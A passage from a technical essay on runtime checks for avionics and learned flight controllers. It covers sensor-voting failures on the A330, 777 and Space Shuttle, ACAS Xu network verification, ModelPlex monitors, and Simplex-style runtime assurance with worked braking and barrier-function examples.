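| 1.2 to about 1.6 s | 50.6° again | about 26° |
| After about 1.6 s | normal | falling gradually from 26° |

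Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computer never rejected the unit. The second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, and the computer averaged 50.6° with the correct 2.3° from sensor 2. The result passed the range check because it was within the permitted −10° to +30°. Two protections against stalling then moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by a combined 10° nose-down. The rate limiter, which should have reduced the effect of a spike, instead kept the false angle high after the spike had gone. The protections stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's control inputs had no effect.

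The designers' false assumption was about how sensors fail. They had allowed for a sudden lasting change, a steady drift, a single spike, and further spikes within the 1.2 seconds. In each case, either the fault is over when the stored value expires or the one-second rule has already removed the unit. A fault that stops and then returns as the stored value expires meets neither condition. A plain median would have stayed near 2.3° throughout, but it would have brought back the problem with sideways flight.

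The rule had worked well until then. The ATSB knew of no other pitch-down from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. It knew of only three occasions when this model of unit had produced such spikes, in over 128 million hours of operation. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that, according to the ATSB's record of the safety issue (2011), wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it.

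The persistence time also matters more in some phases of flight than in others. Below 500 feet, the main stall protection acted only after the angle had been too high for two seconds. Any single spike that long would already have led the computer to reject the unit, so this fault could not trigger the protection near the ground. However, the two-second delay also slowed the response to a real stall.

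### A check on the command itself

The A330 also checked its flight computers' outputs. Each computer had a command channel and a monitor channel. The two channels had separate processors, and different teams wrote their software from the same specification. The monitor channel repeated the calculation and compared its result with the actual position of the elevator. In effect, its result was a reference output, the single output that an independent source gives as correct for a given input.

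This check did register a fault during the first pitch-down, because the two channels' commands disagreed, not because the command was dangerous. Both channels had calculated a nose-down command, as the specification required, but they had sampled the sensor data at slightly different times. The resulting disagreement was brief but lasted long enough to count as a fault. Another computer running the same algorithm took over the elevators and was controlling them when the second pitch-down began.

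Comparing two independent programs can therefore expose a mistake in either program, but not one in the specification they share. Goodloe and Pike use three sets of behaviours, and the nose-down command was in S, the set that the specification allows.

### A known faulty sensor on a Boeing 777

ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) describes a Malaysia Airlines 777 whose crew received a low-airspeed warning while climbing out of Perth on 1 August 2005. The display then showed the aircraft close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The nose pitched up, and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet while its indicated speed fell from 270 knots to 158. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

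The 777's inertial unit had six accelerometers so that it could keep working if one failed. Goodloe and Pike report that accelerometer 5 failed in June 2001 but kept sending high values. The software excluded it and used the others, and the maintenance computer recorded the failure. However, the unit did not check that record when it started up. When accelerometer 6 failed in 2005, the software had registered no other failure since the last start, so it treated accelerometer 5 as healthy and began to use it.

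Here the redundancy check relied on its list of healthy sensors being correct. The aircraft had detected the failure and stored the evidence, but that evidence never reached the program that needed it. Johnson and Holloway quote the investigators' finding that the software allowed "inputs from a known faulty accelerometer to be processed". Goodloe and Pike add that earlier versions of the software contained the same error, but other code had hidden its effect.

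A later check in the primary flight computer reduced the damage by comparing the unit's output with that of a separate backup unit and selecting a middle value. According to Defense Daily's *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment*, analysis and testing during development had indicated that the errors this function guarded against could not occur, and the designers judged it no longer necessary. The function was still in the software in 2005.

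A physical check could have detected the contradiction in the speed display. An aircraft with a normal margin between its slowest and fastest safe speeds cannot be close to both, so at least one of the display's inputs had to be wrong. The crew had to work this out for themselves while the autopilot continued to act on the bad data.

### Healthy computers voted out of the Space Shuttle

Before the launch of Space Shuttle mission STS-124 in 2008, the voting system removed working computers and left the faulty part connected. The Shuttle had four main computers that did the same calculations and compared results. They received sensor data over shared buses from interface units, and a diode in one of these units had failed.

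According to Goodloe and Pike, computer 4 then received wrong data from the unit, and the other computers voted computer 4 out. Three seconds later the same thing happened to computer 2. Flight rules required the crew to power both down. When engineers then queried the unit's built-in test equipment, computer 3 dropped out as well, leaving one of the four computers. The engineers stopped the launch and replaced the interface unit.

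A vote between computers tests their calculations only if they all start from the same input. Suppose an interface unit should send a 7 to four computers, and each has to double it. If computer 4 receives a 9 instead, the answers are 14, 14, 14 and 18, and computer 4 loses the vote even though it did its arithmetic correctly.

If a failing part puts a voltage about halfway between a 0 and a 1 on a shared wire, one computer may read a 0 and another a 1. The designers probably assumed that this could not happen, because every computer was connected to the same wire. Engineers call a fault that shows different values to different observers a Byzantine fault. The computers usually guard against it by exchanging the values they received and agreeing on the input before calculating anything. This requires extra messages and time, which are hard to justify for a fault that the designers believe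 the wiring prevents.

### The A320 recall of 2025

The most recent case concerns a flight control computer's output, and investigators have not yet established which check failed, if any. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising in smooth air pitched down and lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB Reports, *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB*, 2025). The French investigation agency, BEA, reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while control was switching between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers.

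AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's report, which lists a pitch-fault message for the second of those computers, so some check did detect a fault. It is unclear from the published accounts whether it did so before or after the elevator moved.

On 28 November, Airbus told airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that one version of the computer's software, L104, was vulnerable on one type of hardware during solar flares. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. Airlines had to return to the previous version before the next flight. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, puts the number of affected aircraft at around 6,000. It also reports that no solar particle storm was under way on 30 October, which makes a cosmic ray the more likely trigger.

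Either kind of particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Daniels, who worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, is surprised that the new version led to an upset so soon after its release, since engineers have long known about flipped bits and regulators have published guidance on them. The main protection is redundancy, such as voting between channels. The A380 landing-gear software also kept three copies of every critical value to detect and repair damaged ones. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that no other channel cross-checked and that had too little protection of this kind.

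Airbus's instructions give the guess some support. Earlier software on the same hardware was not affected, so the difference must lie in how L104 handled corrupted data. But the regulators have gone no further than EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor".

### Why content was already the weaker part

These cases do not show how often content checks fail, because they are known for having gone wrong. The A330's record of one such accident in 28 million flight hours suggests that a good content check rarely fails.

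Content checks are vulnerable because they have no known correct value to compare a reading with. A timing check compares a message with a table entry, which is right because the integrators decided when the message would be sent. Nobody decides the angle of attack in advance, so to judge whether a reading is true, a content check has to rely on limits, other instruments and assumptions about how equipment breaks. The A330's designers assumed that a spike would either end or persist, the 777's that the list of healthy sensors was complete, and the Shuttle's that every computer on a wire would read the same value. These assumptions were wrong, and even perfect knowledge of the message schedule would not have corrected them.

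None of the three systems contained a learned component. Engineers built them to written specifications, with redundant sensors or computers, and tested them for years. Even so, one faulty unit defeated the checks on the A330 and the Shuttle, and two failed accelerometers defeated them on the 777.

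## What can be specified in advance about a learned controller's outputs?

Because a command, unlike a sensor reading, has no true value to match, a specification of a learned controller's outputs has to state what makes a command acceptable. It can do so at four levels, each stronger than the last:

1. Form and timing: a command in the right format arrives when it is due.
2. Range and rate: each number in the command stays within fixed limits and does not change too fast.
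3. Permitted set: the command is one of those that the specification allows in the current state.
4. Reference output: the command equals the single output that an independent source gives for the same input.

### A system with all four levels

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is a useful example because engineers have written specifications for it at every level. About once per second, it takes seven inputs and issues one of five advisories. The inputs are the distance and direction of another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. "Weak left" and "weak right" call for a turn of 1.5° per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" call for 3° per second.

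The designers of ACAS Xu worked out the best advisories before flight. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability, and stored the expected cost of every advisory in lookup tables. In operation, the system issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables for horizontal avoidance, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 megabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware.

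*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016) proposed two ways to shrink such tables: merging parts that are nearly identical, and training a neural network to approximate the whole table. The networks became a standard test case for neural network verification. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a version in which 45 small networks, needing less than 3 megabytes in total, replaced a table of over 2 gigabytes. These networks are unusual among learned controllers because the table provides a known answer to compare their outputs with.

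### Form, timing, range and rate

The form and timing of a learned controller's outputs can be specified in almost the same way as for avionics traffic. A monitor can check that each command has the right length, holds a valid number in every field and arrives on time. ACAS Xu, for example, must output one of five codes each second. A monitor can treat any missing command from such a controller as a fault, which it cannot do with optional messages on a 1553 bus.

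The timing check is useful even though a network does the same arithmetic every time. When Boniol and colleagues ran the ACAS Xu networks on a small embedded computer, an evaluation took 0.5 milliseconds on average, but the slowest took 16. A delay that long is harmless for a system that has a full second, but it would use up most of the 20 milliseconds available to a 50 Hz controller.

Range limits also carry over from sensor readings to commands, but a command's limits depend on what the motors and airframe can withstand rather than on which readings are physically plausible. Engineers can build these limits into the network by ending it with a function that maps any number into the allowed range. A range check on the output will then fail only if something else breaks, such as the computer's memory.

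Rate limits are harder to set, because a limit tight enough to stop a faulty controller from jerking the aircraft may also stop a good one from dodging an obstacle. The equivalent for collision avoidance is a ban on certain sequences of advisories. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives an example from the vertical version of the system, in which a climb advisory may not directly follow a strong descent advisory.

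### Permitted sets

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, φ1 to φ10, that the ACAS Xu networks should satisfy. Property φ3 covers an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the drone, at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying very fast. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the best score, but does not specify which way to turn or how hard.

Suppose the intruder is 1,650 feet ahead, both aircraft are flying at 1,000 feet per second, and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". The four levels then leave the following choices:

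| Level | Requirement | Advisories that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Form and timing | One of the five codes, on time | 5 |
| Range and rate | A turn of at most 3° per second | 5 |
| Permitted set (φ3) | Anything except "clear of conflict" | 4 |
| Reference output | The table's lowest-cost advisory | 1 |

Other properties leave fewer choices. When the loss of vertical separation is far off, φ7 excludes both strong turns. In some encounters after a "weak left", φ8 allows only another "weak left" or "clear of conflict". If the intruder is very near and approaching from the left, φ5 permits only one output, "strong right".

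If all the distances, angles and speeds in the networks' input range are weighted equally, however, φ3 applies to only about 25 billionths of the possible encounters, and φ5 to about six billionths. A monitor with only these two rules would accept any of the five advisories in every other encounter.

Satisfying a rule about one output also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the example, the aircraft are closing at 2,000 feet per second and will meet in about 0.8 seconds, before the next advisory is due. Even a strong turn that begins at once will move the drone only about 18 feet sideways in that time. All four turns satisfy φ3, but none is likely to help much.

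The whole encounter is what matters, because each advisory changes the situation the next one must handle. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks over whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* and found the compressed system unsafe.

The properties are still useful for finding bad networks. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports that 36 of the 45 networks violated at least one property that applied to them. It adds a final step that corrects each network's output to fit the properties, after which all 36 satisfied them. A permitted set can therefore be used to correct an output as well as reject it, for example by choosing the permitted advisory that the network ranked highest.

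### Deriving the permitted set from a proof

The ACAS Xu properties describe what experts consider sensible advice, but no proof shows that satisfying them avoids a collision. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the runtime check from such a proof.

Engineers first write a hybrid program, which is a model that combines a controller's separate decisions with the continuous motion of the vehicle. Where several commands would be safe, the model leaves the choice open. With a theorem prover, the engineers then prove a statement of the form

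*A* → [*α*\*] *S*.

It means that if condition *A* holds at the start, the safety condition *S* holds after any number of runs of the model *α*, whatever choices are made in each run. Because the model leaves choices open, the proof covers every controller that makes only choices the model allows, including a neural network that nobody can interpret.

For example, suppose a drone must stay at least 10 metres above the ground. Every *T* = 0.02 seconds its controller chooses a climb rate *v*, and the wind adds or subtracts at most *D* = 1 metre per second. If *h* is the current altitude, one cycle of the model has two steps:

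1. The controller chooses any *v* for which *h* + (*v* − *D*)*T* ≥ 10.
2. For up to *T* seconds, the altitude changes at a rate somewhere between *v* − *D* and *v* + *D*.

If the drone starts a cycle at or above 10 metres, the condition in step 1 keeps it there even in the worst wind, so it also starts the next cycle at a safe height. A safe choice always exists, because climbing at 1 metre per second cancels the strongest downdraught.

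A proof about a model applies to a real drone only if the drone behaves like the model. ModelPlex therefore tests whether the model *α* has a run that leads from one measured state, *x*, to the next, *x*⁺, written ⟨*α*⟩(*x* = *x*⁺). *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that engineers cannot finish proving this formula in advance, because *x*⁺ is unknown until the vehicle is running. ModelPlex does most of the proof beforehand, reducing the test to arithmetic that it completes with measurements during operation.

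For the drone, this gives two checks. The controller monitor tests the command before it takes effect:

*v* ≥ *D* + (10 − *h*)/*T*.

At an altitude of 10.05 metres, the right-hand side is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The monitor accepts a descent at 1 metre per second, a hover or a fast climb, but rejects a descent at 2 metres per second. The model monitor tests what happened next:

|*h*⁺ − *h* − *vT*| ≤ *DT*.

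After a command to descend at 1 metre per second, the drone should be within 2 centimetres of 10.03 metres at the end of the cycle. If it is at 10.00 metres, the wind was stronger than the model allows and the proof no longer applies, even though the controller's command was correct.

Unlike a check against a bus schedule, the controller monitor accepts infinitely many commands and does not predict which one the controller will issue. Only the model monitor makes a prediction, which is of the drone's altitude. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that this second check distinguishes ModelPlex from older monitors that test only the controls.

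When the controller monitor rejects a command, a fallback takes over. Mitsch and Platzer's *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) accepts any fallback whose commands always pass the same monitor. In the example, that could be a steady climb at 1 metre per second. The paper also extends the method to imprecise sensors, which the example needs because few altimeters are accurate to 2 centimetres. The example also assumes that the drone can change its climb rate instantly, which a real drone cannot do. A model that includes this limit leads to a stopping-distance condition.

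Learned controllers already use these monitors. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses them to detect when the world departs from the assumptions of the safety proof. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via dL* (2024) proves before operation that a particular network never leaves the permitted set. Such a network would not need a controller monitor, but the model monitor would still be useful because the proof depends on the model.

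A similar derivation works when the network outputs an estimate, such as a position calculated from a camera image. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from a requirement on the whole system and works backwards, through a model of everything except the network and its camera, to a condition on the network's estimates that is sufficient for the system to meet the requirement. Proving that the network always satisfies this condition is infeasible, so a monitor checks the estimates against it during operation.

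### Rules about sequences

Some requirements concern the order and timing of several outputs. Engineers can write them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "within two seconds" to ordinary logic. Suppose a collision-avoidance system has to advise a turn within two seconds of an intruder coming near. With G for "always" and F for "at some point", the rule is

G(near → F₍₀,₂₎ turn).

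A monitor can check this rule by keeping a list of open deadlines. If the intruder comes near at second 10, the monitor records a deadline at second 12. It deletes the deadline if a turn advisory is issued before then, and raises an alarm if second 12 passes without one. To enforce a rule about the past, such as "no strong left within five seconds of a strong right", the monitor stores the time of the last strong right and compares it with the current time. Both rules have a fixed time window, so the monitor needs only a small, fixed amount of memory.

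Signal temporal logic, which applies to continuous measurements, can also show how close a system came to breaking a rule. If two vehicles must always stay 20 metres apart and the smallest gap so far is 23 metres, the margin is 3 metres. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists several monitors of this kind, including one for adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator.

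However, the logic does not define "near". Engineers have to choose a distance, and the monitor has to measure it. If the measurement comes from the same camera and network as the command, both may be wrong at the same time.

### Rules about message contents

The set of permitted outputs can also depend on the state of a message exchange. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) describes Platum, a tool that generates these state-dependent checks for MAVLink, a common protocol between drones and their ground stations.

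In a mission upload, for example, the ground station announces that it will send *N* waypoints, the drone requests them one at a time, and the upload succeeds only when all *N* have arrived. A bug in ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, let a drone accept fewer waypoints than announced and fly a mixture of its old and new missions. Neither a format check nor a physical check would have raised an alarm, because each message was well formed and the flight broke no physical law.

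An engineer using Platum describes each step by its sender, receiver, message type, contents and a condition on those contents. In the upload, *N* must be at least 1 and below a fixed limit, and each waypoint's number must match the one that is due. Platum then checks that no two branches in the specification share a label, every loop includes a message, every unfinished state has a way forward, and every step leads to a state that exists. If these checks pass, it generates a small C program that sits between the ground station and the drone and forwards only the messages that fit the specification.

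Amorim and colleagues tested the program on a simulated upload of 100 waypoints. It added about 4 microseconds to the 9 that the relay already needed. The test measured delay and memory use but not how many faulty or malicious uploads the program would stop. The word "verified" in the title applies only to the structure of the checkers. The C program has not yet been proved to accept only permitted sequences. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020) addresses that missing step for monitors written in a different specification language.

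The structural checks also cannot establish whether a rule matches its author's intent. In the paper's mathematical version of the upload, the waypoint counter must stay below *N*, but a successful upload requires it to equal *N*, so no upload could succeed if the rule were read literally. The version in Platum's own language has the correct limit. None of the four structural checks covers such limits, so an engineer would have to find the mistake by reading or testing.

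The same kind of program could run between a learned planner and an autopilot, checking that the planner's messages are complete, in order and within limits. It could reject waypoints outside a fixed area, because conditions can refer to any number in a message. It couldn't check whether a waypoint is suitable given the weather or battery charge unless the protocol carried that information.

### Reference outputs

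The ACAS Xu tables provide a reference output for every state they cover, so a monitor could reject any advisory that differs from the table's. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it called for a turn.

These figures may exaggerate the networks' errors. The networks date from an early prototype with nine settings for the time until loss of vertical separation, while the tables have ten, so the two probably come from different versions of the system. The comparison also counts a "weak right" in place of a "strong right" as a disagreement equal to a turn in the wrong direction.

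Many disagreements with a reference output may be harmless, because the reference is often stricter than safety requires. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, observed that at very short range the costs of the different advisories are almost equal. A monitor that required the lowest-cost advisory would raise false alarms over advisories that are practically as good. Katz and colleagues mention that a network can sometimes outperform the table, because its output varies smoothly between the table's grid points.

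Damour and colleagues compared the network with the reference table before flight, so the aircraft would not have to carry the whole table. They divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, with table entries at the corners. A box passed if every advisory the network could give inside it matched the table's advisory at one of the corners. A fast verification program settled most boxes in about a quarter of an hour, and slower programs needed two to three days for the rest.

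The aircraft then carries the network and the table entries for the boxes that failed. In flight, the system checks whether the current encounter lies in a failed box. If so, it uses the table; otherwise, it runs the network. The choice depends only on the input, so the system never has to examine the network's advisory. The 2021 study covered a narrow case, with fixed speeds and no vertical separation.

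*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* continued this work by fitting the design to a draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation. In 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* applied the idea to simplified horizontal and vertical versions of the system and published the code. The researchers tested the networks at every grid point, about 2 million for the horizontal version and 36 million for the vertical one. The horizontal networks were right at 99.65% of the points and the vertical networks at 97.77%, which left roughly 7,500 and 810,000 exceptions to store. The complete systems need 4.8 and 223 megabytes, respectively.

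The combined system is always right at the grid points. It moves each real encounter to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory, so the advisory is not guaranteed to be right for the encounter's exact position. The full ACAS X systems have far more states than these versions, so their exception tables would be much larger.

Boniol and colleagues removed the network and converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input. The diagram stores identical parts only once. Because large regions of a table share the same advisory, this reduced each 944-megabyte table to a program of 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes. They tested the program against every table entry and found no differences. On small embedded computers, it took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks.

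The diagrams store only the winning advisory, not the costs. This is enough for one intruder, but with several the system has to combine the costs, and storing them would make the diagrams much larger. Whether the diagrams are exact also depends on how the system reads the table. Boniol and colleagues describe a system that looks up the nearest table entry, while *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes original versions that interpolate between entries. If the system interpolates, a diagram without costs cannot reproduce its advisories between grid points.

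Boniol and colleagues also used the diagrams to test the ten properties on the tables themselves, and four failed on at least one table. The problem may lie in the properties rather than the tables. Katz and colleagues had tested φ5 and φ7 only for encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the tables satisfy both properties there. The two properties fail after other advisories, for which nobody had claimed that they should hold. The other two, φ1 and φ2, restrict costs that the diagrams do not store, so Boniol and colleagues must have tested a reworded version. Even so, a monitor that enforced φ5 after a "weak right" would sometimes overrule the system's own reference, and someone would have to decide which of the two specifications is right.

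### Does a full specification make learning unnecessary?

One objection is that anyone who could write down the expected output could implement that specification directly and would not need a learned controller.

The history of ACAS Xu largely supports the objection. The networks only made the tables smaller, without adding any knowledge to them. Once an exact method made the tables small enough to use on an aircraft, the case for a network became weak, at least for encounters with one intruder.

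A reference may be too large or too slow to fly alone. This was a fair reason for using networks in ACAS Xu, although the difficulty was size rather than speed, since a table lookup on a desktop computer took about 0.1 milliseconds on average, far less than the second available. But a reference that is too large or too slow to fly as a controller is also too large or too slow to fly as a monitor, so it can help only before flight, by showing where the network is wrong. The aircraft can then carry the corrections, as in the design by Damour and colleagues.

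A reference may also cover only some of the inputs. Property φ5, for example, gives a complete answer in a tiny region and none elsewhere. A learned controller is still needed for the remaining inputs, but the reference cannot check its outputs there.

Checking an output can be easier than producing it. The altitude monitor in the ModelPlex example needs only a few arithmetic operations. It can check a controller that flies through a forest or lands on a moving ship, even though it contains no information about how to do either. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) recommends machine learning for functions that are "difficult or impossible to implement using classical programming", such as navigation by camera. Engineers can't write a reference output for every camera image, but they can still specify limits on altitude, speed and distance.

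Checking is easier partly because the standard is lower. A drone that hovers at 11 metres until its battery runs out passes the altitude check for almost the whole flight without doing its job. A permitted set can prevent some kinds of harm, but it cannot show that the controller performs well.

The objection therefore applies to complete reference outputs but not to permitted sets. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, reach a similar position for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. They accept that nobody can completely specify such a model's behaviour, but recommend contracts that state which outputs are admissible, how quickly they must arrive and under what conditions they should be reliable. The contracts may describe sets or probabilities instead of single values.

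### Predicting the inputs instead

Susmit Jha, John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar proposed changing the target of the prediction to the next sensor readings. An autonomous vehicle maintains a world model, an internal description of the objects around it and how they are moving, and a program can use this model to predict those readings. If the model places a car 30 metres ahead and closing at 10 metres per second, the next reading, a tenth of a second later, should be about 29 metres.

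*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how to interpret differences between a model's predictions and sensor readings. If readings differ from the prediction for only one sensor, or one related group such as the front cameras, that sensor or group is probably wrong, and the system can update the model from the others. If the readings of many sensors differ, the world has probably changed in a way that the model did not predict. An unexpected result from a learned component may count as a sensor error, while one from a conventional sensor with a long record may be a reason to correct the model.

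This check resembles the A330's comparison of three sensors and the calculation of an angle of attack from other measurements. It suits learned systems because physical objects move fairly predictably over a tenth of a second, whatever the controller does. It may also catch a perception network that suddenly stops detecting a pedestrian. But it doesn't check the command itself, and a controller with perfect information about an approaching aircraft can still turn towards it.

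## Can a monitor keep a learned controller safe without predicting its outputs?

A monitor can judge a command without predicting it, by checking whether a simple, trusted controller could still keep the aircraft safe if it took over a moment after the command took effect. If it could, the monitor can accept the command, however unusual. If not, the monitor has to intervene before the command takes effect. Runtime assurance is an architecture based on this test, in which a trusted monitor and a trusted backup bound the behaviour of an untrusted function.

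### The Simplex architecture

The classic form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which was meant to let engineers try ambitious new controllers on dangerous equipment without relying on them for safety. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software in a running system. They credit Lui Sha with applying it to aerospace in 2001, under the slogan "using simplicity to control complexity".

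A learned controller can take the place of the ambitious one. Each control cycle then has up to five steps:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The backup controller, which is simpler and trusted, computes its own command, so that a safe one is ready.
3. The monitor tests whether the backup could still keep the system safe if the learned controller's command took effect.
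4. A switch sends exactly one of the two commands to the motors or control surfaces.
5. If the backup is in control, the monitor also tests whether it can return control to the learned controller.

The last step, returning control to the learned controller, needs care. If the backup brakes a vehicle in front of a wall and the monitor returns control as soon as the vehicle is slow enough, the learned controller will probably accelerate again, and the two controllers may then alternate many times a second. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. A common remedy is hysteresis, setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Another is a "latched" design, in which the backup stays in control until the system meets a separate list of criteria.

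Nesti and colleagues also addressed the software around the neural network. Neural networks usually run on large general-purpose operating systems, which are open to attack and sometimes deliver results late. The researchers therefore divided one chip into two isolated domains, much as ARINC 653 separates programs into partitions. The network runs on Linux in one domain. The monitor, backup, sensors and actuators are in the other, so a crash on the Linux side cannot disable them. If the network misses a deadline, the monitor can treat the missing command like a dangerous one and switch to the backup. In tests on a real inverted pendulum and a small rover, the backup prevented failures caused by the learned component.

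An earlier variant, Neural Simplex (2020), retrained the network during operation whenever the monitor rejected its commands, to make takeovers rarer. The retrained network differs from the one engineers tested, but the safety argument still holds because it does not depend on the network.

### Recoverable states

A recoverable state is one from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a definition that a computer can evaluate during flight. It has four ingredients:

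- *h*(*x*) is a number that is zero or more when state *x* obeys the safety rules. For an altitude floor, it could be the height above the floor.
- φ(*t*, *x*) is the state that the system reaches if the backup controls it for *t* seconds, starting from *x*.
- *B* is a small set of states in which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as a hover well inside the permitted area.
- *T* is the time the backup has to reach *B*.

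State *x* is recoverable if

*h*(φ(*t*, *x*)) ≥ 0 for every *t* from 0 to *T*, and φ(*T*, *x*) is in *B*.

A state is recoverable if the backup can take the system from there to a safe resting condition without breaking a rule on the way. If the monitor accepts only commands that lead from one recoverable state to another, the system stays recoverable while the learned controller is in charge. When the monitor rejects a command, the backup can still reach a safe resting condition. This holds whichever commands the learned controller chooses. ModelPlex relies on similar reasoning and uses a theorem prover to establish the guarantee.

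Only some of the states that obey the safety rules are recoverable. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an aircraft flying in formation at exactly the minimum distance from its leader, which has not yet broken a rule but is closing too fast for any command to prevent a collision. A monitor on a 1553 bus can report a late reply after the deadline has passed, usually with little harm, but a monitor that waits for an aircraft to cross a boundary may report the violation too late to prevent an accident.

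### When to switch

The calculation is simplest for a vehicle moving straight towards a boundary. Suppose it is travelling at *v* = 20 metres per second, and the backup can brake at *b* = 4 m/s². The learned controller can accelerate at up to *a* = 2 m/s², and *τ* = 0.3 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of braking.

The monitor has no prediction of what the learned controller will do during those 0.3 seconds, so it has to assume full acceleration. The vehicle then covers

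20 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 6.09 metres

before the brakes act, and reaches 20 + 2 × 0.3 = 20.6 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes another

20.6² / (2 × 4) = 53.05 metres.

The monitor must therefore switch when the boundary is about 59.1 metres away. In general, it switches when the distance *d* falls to

*d* = *vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)² / (2*b*).

A monitor that ignored the delay would calculate a stopping distance of 20² / 8 = 50 metres and switch that far from the boundary. The vehicle would then cross the boundary at about 8.5 metres per second. If the monitor switched only when the vehicle crossed the boundary, the vehicle would stop 59 metres past it.

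The delay has to include all the time between the measurement and the braking. If the monitor runs 50 times a second and the designers forgot the 0.02 seconds between checks, the true switching distance is about 60 centimetres longer. An error in the braking figure matters much more. On a wet surface that allows only 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 76.8 metres, so if the monitor still switched at 59.1 metres, the vehicle would run nearly 18 metres past the boundary.

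This calculation assumes nothing about the learned controller except that it cannot accelerate the vehicle at more than 2 m/s². The motors may guarantee that limit, or a range check can enforce it. The harder facts to establish are about the vehicle, the ground and the brakes.

An aircraft has no such short formula, so engineers find its recoverable states in other ways. For a simple system, they can calculate a region of recoverable states before operation. Nesti and colleagues did this for their pendulum, using a method that may leave out some recoverable states but never includes an unrecoverable one. For the rover, whose surroundings are hard to put into equations, they chose limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. These limits are easy to check, but how well they work depends on the engineers' judgement.

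The monitor can also simulate the backup during operation. Black-Box Simplex (2022) uses this approach in a general design where neither controller needs its own safety proof. Before accepting a command from the learned controller, the monitor checks the complete sequence of backup commands that would follow. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and lets the command through. If not, the vehicle follows the sequence stored one step earlier.

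Military aircraft had been using a similar kind of look-ahead for years. *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, by NASA's Mark Skoog, describes how a ground-collision avoidance system predicts the available escape paths and the future threat, and only then determines whether to evade. The US Air Force has such a system on its F-16s, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a collision with the ground. The untrusted controller in this case is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

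### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switch gives one controller full control, which is a crude response when a command is only slightly too aggressive. A control-barrier-function filter instead changes the command only as much as needed to keep the state safe.

The filter needs a function *h* that is zero or more in safe states. It then requires every command *u* to satisfy

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

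where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. If *u*ₗ is the learned controller's command, the filter solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₗ‖² subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

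When *u*ₗ already satisfies the condition, the solution is *u*ₗ itself and the filter changes nothing.

For the vehicle, the distance to the boundary seems the natural choice for *h*. It doesn't work, because the distance changes at a rate set by the current speed, whatever acceleration the controller commands. The filter needs a function that includes speed, such as

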